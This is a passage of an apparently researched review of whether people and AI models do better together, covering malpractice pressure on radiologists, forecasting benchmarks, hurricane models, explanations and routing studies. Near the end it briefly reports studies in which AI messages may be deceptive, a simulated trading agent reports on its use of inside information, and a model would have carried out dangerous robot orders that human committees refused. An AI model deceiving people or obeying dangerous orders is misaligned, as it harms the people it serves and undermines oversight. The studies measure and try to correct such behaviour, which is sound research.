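Doctors may also have legal reasons to defer to AI. In experiments reported in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered malpractice claims against radiologists (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*; Brown University, 2025, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When the AI had detected the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with only half when the AI had missed it too. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer.

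The study measured jurors' opinions, not the accuracy of doctors or AI. The only disagreements it covered were ones in which the AI was right, the doctor was wrong and the patient was harmed. A doctor who overrules a false alarm will rarely end up in court, so jurors will seldom see how often doctors are right to overrule the AI. If doctors respond by accepting every warning, they will make fewer mistaken overrides but also fewer correct ones, so more patients will have unnecessary scans.

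Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability could explain their results. A radiologist worried about missing something might raise her probability estimate when the AI's is higher but never lower it when the AI's is lower. The data did not fit this pattern, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI indicated that a condition was absent. However, they were reading old cases in an experiment, where a mistake could not lead to a lawsuit.

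In the KevinMD podcast *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of a large malpractice insurer warns that doctors also take a legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care. He has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI so far, so this risk and the risk of disagreeing with the AI are both still largely hypothetical.

Some changes could reduce the pressure to defer to the AI. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when Bernstein and colleagues told jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors in a follow-up study were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one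 who had read it only afterwards. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an opinion without the AI's influence, but it takes time that many radiologists may not have.

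## Do people and models know different things? The record in forecasting

In some of the medical studies, the "right answer" was only other doctors' opinion, and in most of the studies a doctor had to decide how much to trust the AI. Forecasting avoids both difficulties. When people and programs estimate the probability of an election result, the election later shows whose estimate was closer. They can also forecast separately, and anyone can then average the two probabilities without either side revising its forecast. If the average is more accurate than both forecasts, the two must have made partly different errors.

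### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

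Suppose a person says 60%, a machine says 90%, and the event happens. The person scores 0.16, the machine 0.01, and their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. That is better than the average of their two scores, 0.085, but worse than the machine. Over many questions,

B(average forecast) = [B(person) + B(machine)] / 2 − D/4,

where B is the mean Brier score and D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. It follows that the plain average beats the best member exactly when D is more than twice the gap between their scores. If the forecasts always differ by 10 percentage points, D is 0.01, so the weaker member can be up to 0.005 worse and still help. If they differ by 20 points, the weaker member can be up to 0.02 worse. When the two are equally accurate, the average beats both unless they always give the same probability.

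### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies were combining statistical forecasts with human judgement long before language models existed. Typically, a program predicts demand for a product from past sales, and an employee called a demand planner raises or lowers the prediction. The planner is supposed to allow for things the program has no data on, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what happened. In three of the companies, judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

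This pattern fits the idea that planners help when they have private information. A planner who hears that a supermarket has cancelled its order has good reason to change the forecast a lot, while a planner with no news may still make a small change. An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. If the program predicts 100 sales and the true figure will be 110, raising the forecast to 115 helps, but raising it to 125 hurts. Small adjustments rarely overshoot by that much, so the harmful ones probably went in the wrong direction, as about half of random adjustments would.

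Planners can also read too much into private information. In the working paper that preceded the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) found that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news, and suspected a general bias towards optimism. The planners never forecast without the program, so the study shows that teams often beat the program, but not how they compared with a person alone.

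### Adding a model to a crowd

In the late 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a competition for systems that combined human and machine forecasts of world events. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe one of these systems in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023). It combined statistical models' forecasts with those of more than 1,000 people, who made forecasts on 398 questions over eight months. The system achieved augmentation, because it was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts.

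Later studies also scored the machine by itself. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Danny Halawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for news and then gave a probability. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used four models without access to search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a stronger system that searches repeatedly and combines ten of its own forecasts. The table gives Brier scores.

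| Study | People | Best machine alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.146 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |

"People" here means a crowd of forecasters or the price in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. About a tenth of the outside forecasts in Tiwari and colleagues' study, however, came from statistical models. In all three studies the machine was clearly worse than the people, yet adding its forecasts to theirs reduced the people's error by 2% to 4%, which is synergy. A formula gave the machine a modest weight on every question, so no one had to recognise when it was right.

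The gain depended on how much the crowd already knew. Tiwari and colleagues divided the market and crowd questions into four groups by number of participants. The models' average weight was 0.20 in the group with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the group with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was close to zero, probably because a big market's prices already reflect most of what a small model could add.

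All three studies tested machines on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests, which would make the machine, and therefore the combination, look more accurate than it is. The researchers took precautions against this. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

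### Giving each forecaster an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues let 991 participants consult a language model while answering six forecasting questions. One group had an assistant set up to imitate superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Another had an assistant set up to be overconfident and ignore base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities.

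People with either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one unusual question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The poor assistant may have helped because it still supplied useful facts, or because arguing with it made people think harder. Either way, much of the benefit did not come from good probabilities. The difference between the assistants is uncertain because the study used only six questions. It also didn't score the assistants alone, so it shows that they improved people's forecasts but not whether people with an assistant beat the assistant by itself.

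*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out that if everyone receives the same advice, a tool can improve each person's forecast without adding to what the group knows. It can even make the group's forecast less accurate. Suppose 100 people make forecasts whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average error is 0.11. If a shared assistant cuts each person's error variance by a quarter but raises the correlation to 0.3, the variance of the average error rises to 0.23.

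### Machines level with the best people

The machines in those studies were weaker than the crowds they joined. The best models now match skilled forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, sets 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as inflation figures and share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 that the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better).

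By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute estimates how they would compare on questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound.

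The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting people each season. Its team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots against Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
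|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking, but as teams the two sides were almost exactly level. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

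People can still improve a forecast when they are only as accurate as the bots. By the rule for averages, the average of two equally accurate forecasters is well placed to beat both. If the Pros and the bots each had a Brier score of 0.1 and always differed by 10 percentage points, their average would score 0.0975.

However, the "human" forecasts may already rely partly on AI. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros do the same, Metaculus is partly comparing human-machine teams with machines, and a tie would mean that those teams have no synergy.

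### When one forecast already contains the other

A model that has seen the market price is no longer an independent source. Bots in the main ForecastBench ranking receive the market's forecast along with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies an accurate market scores well, but averaging its forecast with the market's is no better than using the market alone.

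Tiwari and colleagues measured the loss directly by giving their models the same questions with and without the outside forecast. With it, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the correlation between their forecasts and the outside one rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the maximum gain from combining the two fell by half. People who copy a machine's answers likewise become more accurate but contribute less to the team.

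*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants were significantly less accurate than the market price. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw one from ten days earlier. But about three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than copying the older price would have.

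The superforecasters saw the market price too, and they seem to have improved on it. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Cassi AI's system was the only other entrant with a comparable lead. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entrants at once, though Dominus argues that these two entrants should be treated separately because other people had singled them out beforehand.

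Showing a machine the market price can still be a good way to combine its forecast with the market's, as long as nobody counts the price twice. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the market scored 0.096 (lower is better).

This comparison suggests that people can improve a machine that is better than they are, though 76 questions are too few to be sure. The same report concludes that the market added no information on these questions, because mixing the system's forecast with the price gave a worse score, 0.079. But the forecast in that mix scored 0.075, the same as the version that was given the price, so it apparently already included the market's information. The first comparison is therefore the fairer test of whether the market had information to add.

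### Where people add nothing

Even an independent human forecast sometimes adds nothing to a model's. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) mixes market forecasts of influenza with those of FluSight, which combines many disease models. The mix with the best Brier score gave the market a weight of zero. The researchers chose the weight on the same events they used to score it. This makes it easier to find some use for the market, so the zero is convincing for those events. Traders betting on flu may have had no information that the models lacked.

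Results can differ between fields even when the method is the same. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compares markets in which people, programs or both bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The mixed market was clearly the most accurate in one field, but people alone did best in two others.

People and machines can also make the same mistake. According to Alexander, top human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. If an event happens, a 5% forecast for it scores 0.90, and averaging that forecast with another 5% forecast leaves the score unchanged.

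People may have more to contribute on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, and were working on a better way to measure this.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is a test case in which the team can always see its best member's answer. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study many computer models before they issue an official forecast. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that these have included Google DeepMind's AI model since 2025. The forecasters could at least match that model by copying its forecast.

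Official forecasts have not matched DeepMind's model in predicting storms' paths. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026. DeepMind's track forecasts were also better at most time horizons in 2025. On storms' strength, DeepMind only kept pace with the official forecasts, and the best results came from a formula that combines several models and corrects their biases.

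In their defence, the forecasters say they aim for consistency as well as accuracy. Models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and an official forecast that did the same would make it hard to decide on an evacuation. Forecasters therefore change the official forecast gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, writes that it knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts were more accurate than the official ones but jumped around far more.

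This is a reasonable case for keeping people in charge, but it is not evidence that they improve the predicted track. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) says the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools. Early, accurate warnings also matter for evacuations, and *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) says the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

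We also don't know how much of the 30% results from keeping forecasts consistent. If the model shifts a storm's path 100 miles east and the forecaster moves hers only 50, she is 50 miles off if the shift was right. But if the model swings back, her error is half what it would have been had she followed the full shift. Gradual changes can therefore improve accuracy when the swings are mostly noise. The forecasters may also have given too much weight to weaker models, which would be ordinary under-reliance.

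Averaging DeepMind's latest few forecasts could help separate these explanations. The average would include just enough forecasts to make the predicted path as steady as the official one. If this smoothed forecast still beat the official one, consistency would not explain the gap.

Experience may help forecasters judge which model to trust. Lowry notes that in 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths very well but predicted strength worse than a simple historical average did. A forecaster who knew this could use the model for paths and ignore it for strength, but a formula that had a record of past errors could do the same.

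### A test of whether people still add information

The leaderboards show who forecasts better, but not whether people and machines would do better together. To find that out, researchers would collect forecasts from skilled people working without AI and from the best available machine, before either had seen the other's forecast or a market price. They would use one set of questions to choose the weights for a combined forecast, then test it on later questions. If the combination gave people some weight and beat the machine on the later questions, people would have added information.

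Another useful test would replace the people with a second machine. Combining forecasts can improve accuracy just by averaging out random error, and a second program might do that more cheaply than people. People would have to reduce the error by more than the second machine did to show that they knew something machines don't. A third group could see the machine's forecast and adjust it, as demand planners do. This would show whether people can use their own information effectively or need a formula to incorporate it for them.

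The test would need roughly 1,250 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain from averaging, assuming people and machine each had a Brier score of 0.1 and their forecasts differed by 10 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. It could supply part of the evidence, but only if the superforecasters answer without seeing the market price this time.

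## Can a better procedure recover the lost gain?

In the forecasting studies, people and programs mostly worked separately, and a formula combined their answers. In most other experiments, both members did the whole task, and the person then decided whose answer to use without knowing where the machine was weak. The problem may be this procedure rather than the pairing itself. Kasparov concluded roughly the same when he credited the amateurs' win in freestyle chess to a better process.

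The bird experiment supports this view, because the people who achieved synergy with the machine had been warned where it was weak. But a remedy has to make people more selective about when they trust the machine, not just raise or lower their trust overall.

### Explaining the machine's answer

The most popular remedy has been to have the machine explain its answers, in the hope that a bad explanation will alert people to a wrong answer. Early experiments seemed encouraging because explanations raised people's accuracy. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in all the earlier experiments they reviewed, the machine alone would have been more accurate than the team. In one experiment on nutrition, people alone were right 46% of the time, the machine alone 75% and the team 74%.

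They therefore ran an experiment in which the human and the machine were about equally good at the task. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone except the unaided participants saw the machine's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the machine, or an expert's written argument for an answer.

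The teams beat both of their members on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the confidence figure alone. The explanations made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that gave reasons for the alternative answer as well when the machine was unsure, and it did no better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no benefit from explanations in their pooled comparison.

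### Making people think first

Perhaps people don't read explanations closely enough to catch the mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think harder. Their 199 online participants tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change that answer.

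The three designs together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need the help more.

Reducing over-reliance does not guarantee a better team. In the example of 100 cases, the team scores 81.8 when the person accepts 90% of the right advice that contradicts her and 70% of the wrong advice. Suppose that thinking harder lowers those rates to 75% and 50%. Her acceptance of wrong advice falls by 20 points and her acceptance of right advice by only 15, yet the team's score drops to 81.0, because the advice that contradicts her is more often right than wrong.

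There is little newer evidence that answering first improves the final decision. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed answering first as an idea for future tests, especially on cases where the machine is confidently wrong. The better argument for answering first is that it records what the person thought before the machine could influence her. A formula or a supervisor can then use that answer, even if she later abandons it.

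### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The most successful procedure in this literature takes the choice away from the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They built an AI checker that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence.

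The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers were right on 75.1% individually, and on 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote of several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised the overall score to 89.3%, which is synergy. The gain is about 30 sentences. It may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, although other cut-offs also beat the checker.

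Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping the workers with these doubtful sentences. Showing workers the checker's full output, including its reasoning and verdict, worked very well when the checker was right but made them do significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The only help that raised average accuracy was a list of search results and quotations with no reasoning or verdict.

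| What workers saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

With this help, routing reached 91.3%. It isn't clear how much of the extra two points came from the evidence, because the unaided judgements came from an earlier round and some of the workers had practised since. In a third round, unaided workers' individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing to them scored 90.3%, so routing still helped after people had practised. By then the quotations, which had been the best form of help, made no significant difference, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

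### The same method on other subjects

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this success would carry over. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, web searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 online workers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The routing tests left out one source because the model already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

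On the 952 test questions from the other eight, the model scored 68.9% and the workers' majority vote 49.9%. The vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), so a perfect selector would have scored about 77.8%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study had only about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting such a small effect.

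In the fact-checking study, people did better than the checker on the sentences it was unsure about. In the other study, they did worse than the model. On 122 of the questions that GPT-5-mini was least sure about, the workers were right only 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. Low confidence often meant that a question was hard for both the workers and the model. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

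Xu and colleagues also showed workers the model's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. The workers' accuracy rose to 38.3%, just above the model's. But the gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Workers also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

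### Splitting the task

When two members each do the whole task, they duplicate most of the work. It might be better to divide a question into parts and give each part to whichever member can handle it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answer them. People answered the subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, about a fifth of the total, and the model then assembled a final answer.

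Compared with unaided workers, this raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on web searches. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science and did not improve it on deception. These figures are rough, since each source supplied only about 15 of the test questions on average. The gain on stories is also weak evidence for teamwork, because the model passed just 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so most of the improvement must have come from the model's own answers.

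Splitting the task failed on deception because the model wrote subtasks about the conversation's topic rather than the assistant's behavior. For a conversation about gardening, for example, it wrote subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by making the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. But the model still did most of the work. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mainly reviewed its answers.

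Splitting a question into subtasks can also lose a correct answer that the model already has. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. The model's final answer was correct, but the workers saw only its subtasks. The three workers each started from a different suggested fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

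### The largest test so far

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of these remedies, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The workers judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an order, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

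A perfect selector would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet and 62.5% for the unaided committees, because people and models made fairly different mistakes. On the test questions, the error correlation was 0.41 between a committee and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A perfect selector would therefore gain more from pairing either model with a committee than from pairing the two models, even though the committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet.

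The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence figures. In the other, Gemini split the task in the way described above. The table shows the committees' accuracy. Its third column is calculated from the published shares.

| Help | All questions | Questions the model got right | Questions the model got wrong |
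|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees with help made many more of the same mistakes as the model. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the perfect selector's score fell from 78% to about 72%. Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another candidate was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet favoured, so either its reasons must have persuaded them or they found the same wrong answer attractive themselves.

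We can't be sure that the help caused the difference. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and had no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have taken part. Only 11 people judged the robot's orders without help, compared with 43 who had subtasks. Some of the advice was also worse than it needed to be, because the models could search the web when the researchers scored them alone on factual and cultural questions, but not when they were helping people. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered the committees' accuracy by 26 points.

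The size of the opportunity can't be generalized to ordinary work either. The researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected many because models did too well. On one rejected dataset, the machine was right 96% of the time, so the opportunity couldn't have exceeded 4%. The workers were not specialists, and experts might have caught more errors.

### Why routing recovered so little

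Shi and colleagues tested 260 routing set-ups that varied in dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with models. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better source. Even this figure overstates how well routing performs, because for each set-up they counted whichever routing rule did best on the test questions.

Routing questions by confidence does slightly better when the datasets are pooled. Across 3,163 test questions, Sonnet scored 67.0% and unaided committees scored 64.6%. A rule that followed whichever was more confident scored 67.9%. That gain over Sonnet is statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of the 12 points a perfect selector would gain. The pooled result is higher partly because more than a third of the questions came from the cultural dataset, where routing worked fairly well.

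Routing can go wrong, as it did on the robot questions. Unaided committees were right on 84.7% of them and Sonnet on 78.3%, but the same rule scored only 79.3%. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so its confidence was high and the rule kept selecting its answer. On dangerous orders, the team therefore missed 39 corrections that people would have made.

More elaborate routers have not solved the problem. Shi and colleagues trained a program on past cases to predict from a small model's internal activity whether people or the model would do better. Out of about 3,100 questions, it sent 96% to people and got 13 more right than people alone. In another test, a language model read each question and applied rules about human strengths that the researchers had drawn from Xu and colleagues' data. It did no better than the AI alone, which suggests that patterns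 from one set of tasks may not apply to another. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the best way to defer to people is computationally infeasible in general.

### Finding cases that look the same to the algorithm

A router that relies on the machine's confidence can miss cases where the person knows something the machine doesn't. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a method that looks for such cases directly. If two patients have identical data, a formula must give them the same score, so a doctor who can tell which of them is in danger must be using information that isn't in the data.

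Few patients are exactly identical, so the method groups cases that are effectively the same to the algorithm:

1. Choose the algorithms that could realistically do the job.
2. Use past cases to form groups within which none of these algorithms' predictions says much about the outcome.
3. In each group, check whether the expert's predictions follow the outcome. If they do, base the group's predictions on the expert's. Otherwise, use the group's average outcome.

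Formally, a group S qualifies if every algorithm *f* in the chosen set satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where X is the data the algorithm sees, Y is the outcome, and α is a small number. The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so a value near zero means that the algorithm's predictions are almost useless for ranking cases within the group. Alur and colleagues prove that in every such group

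(error using the expert) + 4 × Cov(Y, expert's prediction)² ≤ (error of any algorithm in the set) + 2α,

where error means average squared error. The more closely the expert's predictions follow the outcome within the group, the larger the guaranteed gain. An expert with nothing to add gets no weight. The person can be less accurate than the algorithm overall and doesn't have to be certain, as Peng and colleagues' safe rule for overruling a machine requires. The team needs past cases with known outcomes instead, and future cases have to resemble them.

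In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use a standard nine-item score to judge which of these patients need admission. Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to admit still generally predicted who would suffer serious harm. The doctors could examine the patients, so it makes sense that they had information the score doesn't include.

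Alur and colleagues tested eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight classified the condition as present on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). On this group, three radiologists scored higher than every algorithm on a correlation-based measure of accuracy.

That measure gives a score of zero to anyone who answers "yes" every time, however often "yes" is right. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right on 106. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the sick ones, for a total of 107 correct diagnoses. Another also got 107, and the third got 97. For these patients, replacing the algorithms with any one of the radiologists would have added at most one correct diagnosis.

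The radiologists did have useful information. Giving every patient in the group the same 72% chance of having the condition produces an average squared error of 0.203. Adjusting that probability according to the first radiologist's answer reduces the error to 0.187, or by about 8%. A person's opinion can make a probability more accurate even if it is rarely strong enough to reverse a diagnosis.

The cultural questions in Shi and colleagues' data contain a similar group. Each question asked which of several statements were true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, Sonnet was right and people wrong on 133 questions, and the reverse on 20. Using people's answers only when Sonnet marked more than one statement would have raised Sonnet's score by about six points, far more than any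 of the routers achieved. However, this rule comes from the same data used to score it. Also, nearly all the questions had exactly one true statement, so telling Sonnet to choose only one might have produced much of the gain without any people.

### Absent, or present and unused?

The three studies that combined people's and language models' answers by routing differ on how much gain can be recovered. In these studies, people worked without help, and their scores come from majority or committee votes.

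| Questions | Machine alone | People alone | Routing | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Eight mixed sources | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| AI safety, test questions with Sonnet | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

Fact-checking by routing beat both of its members, though the whole gap between the last two columns could still be counted as waste. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the perfect selector may be the right standard for high-stakes decisions. Any team that only chooses between its members' answers, including this one, fails by that standard.

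The perfect selector's score also overstates what people know, because it includes lucky guesses. When the answer is yes or no, a coin toss is right on half the questions the machine gets wrong. A perfect selector choosing between a coin toss and a machine that scores 65.3% would therefore score 82.6%, more than the 78.0% for Sonnet and the committees. No procedure could recover that gain, because nothing about a coin toss shows when it is right.

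For this reason, most of the large apparent opportunity on deception may not be real. On the test questions about deceptive messages, unaided committees scored 46.9% and Sonnet 46.6%, both slightly worse than tossing a coin. A perfect selector would have scored 61.5%, but that doesn't mean either member could recognise deception. Some gain may still be recoverable in narrower cases. When a simulated trading agent reported honestly on its use of inside information, people correctly cleared 31 reports that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive, while Sonnet correctly cleared only two that people had flagged.

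On the robot questions, the human committees clearly knew something that Sonnet did not. In one group of orders, they correctly refused 48 dangerous ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet caught only two that they missed. But the committees were the better member here, and letting them decide every case would have captured most of the available gain, so the routers followed Sonnet too often.

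Better procedures can recover some of the lost gain, but only on tasks where people have useful information and there is a way to tell in advance when to use it. The clearest unused gain is in fact-checking, where people did better than the machine on sentences that could be identified from the machine's confidence, and a simple rule recovered part of the difference. Emergency medicine is also promising, because doctors can see things the score doesn't include. There is little to recover where the machine is almost always right, or where people lack the knowledge to correct it, as with online workers answering graduate-level science questions.
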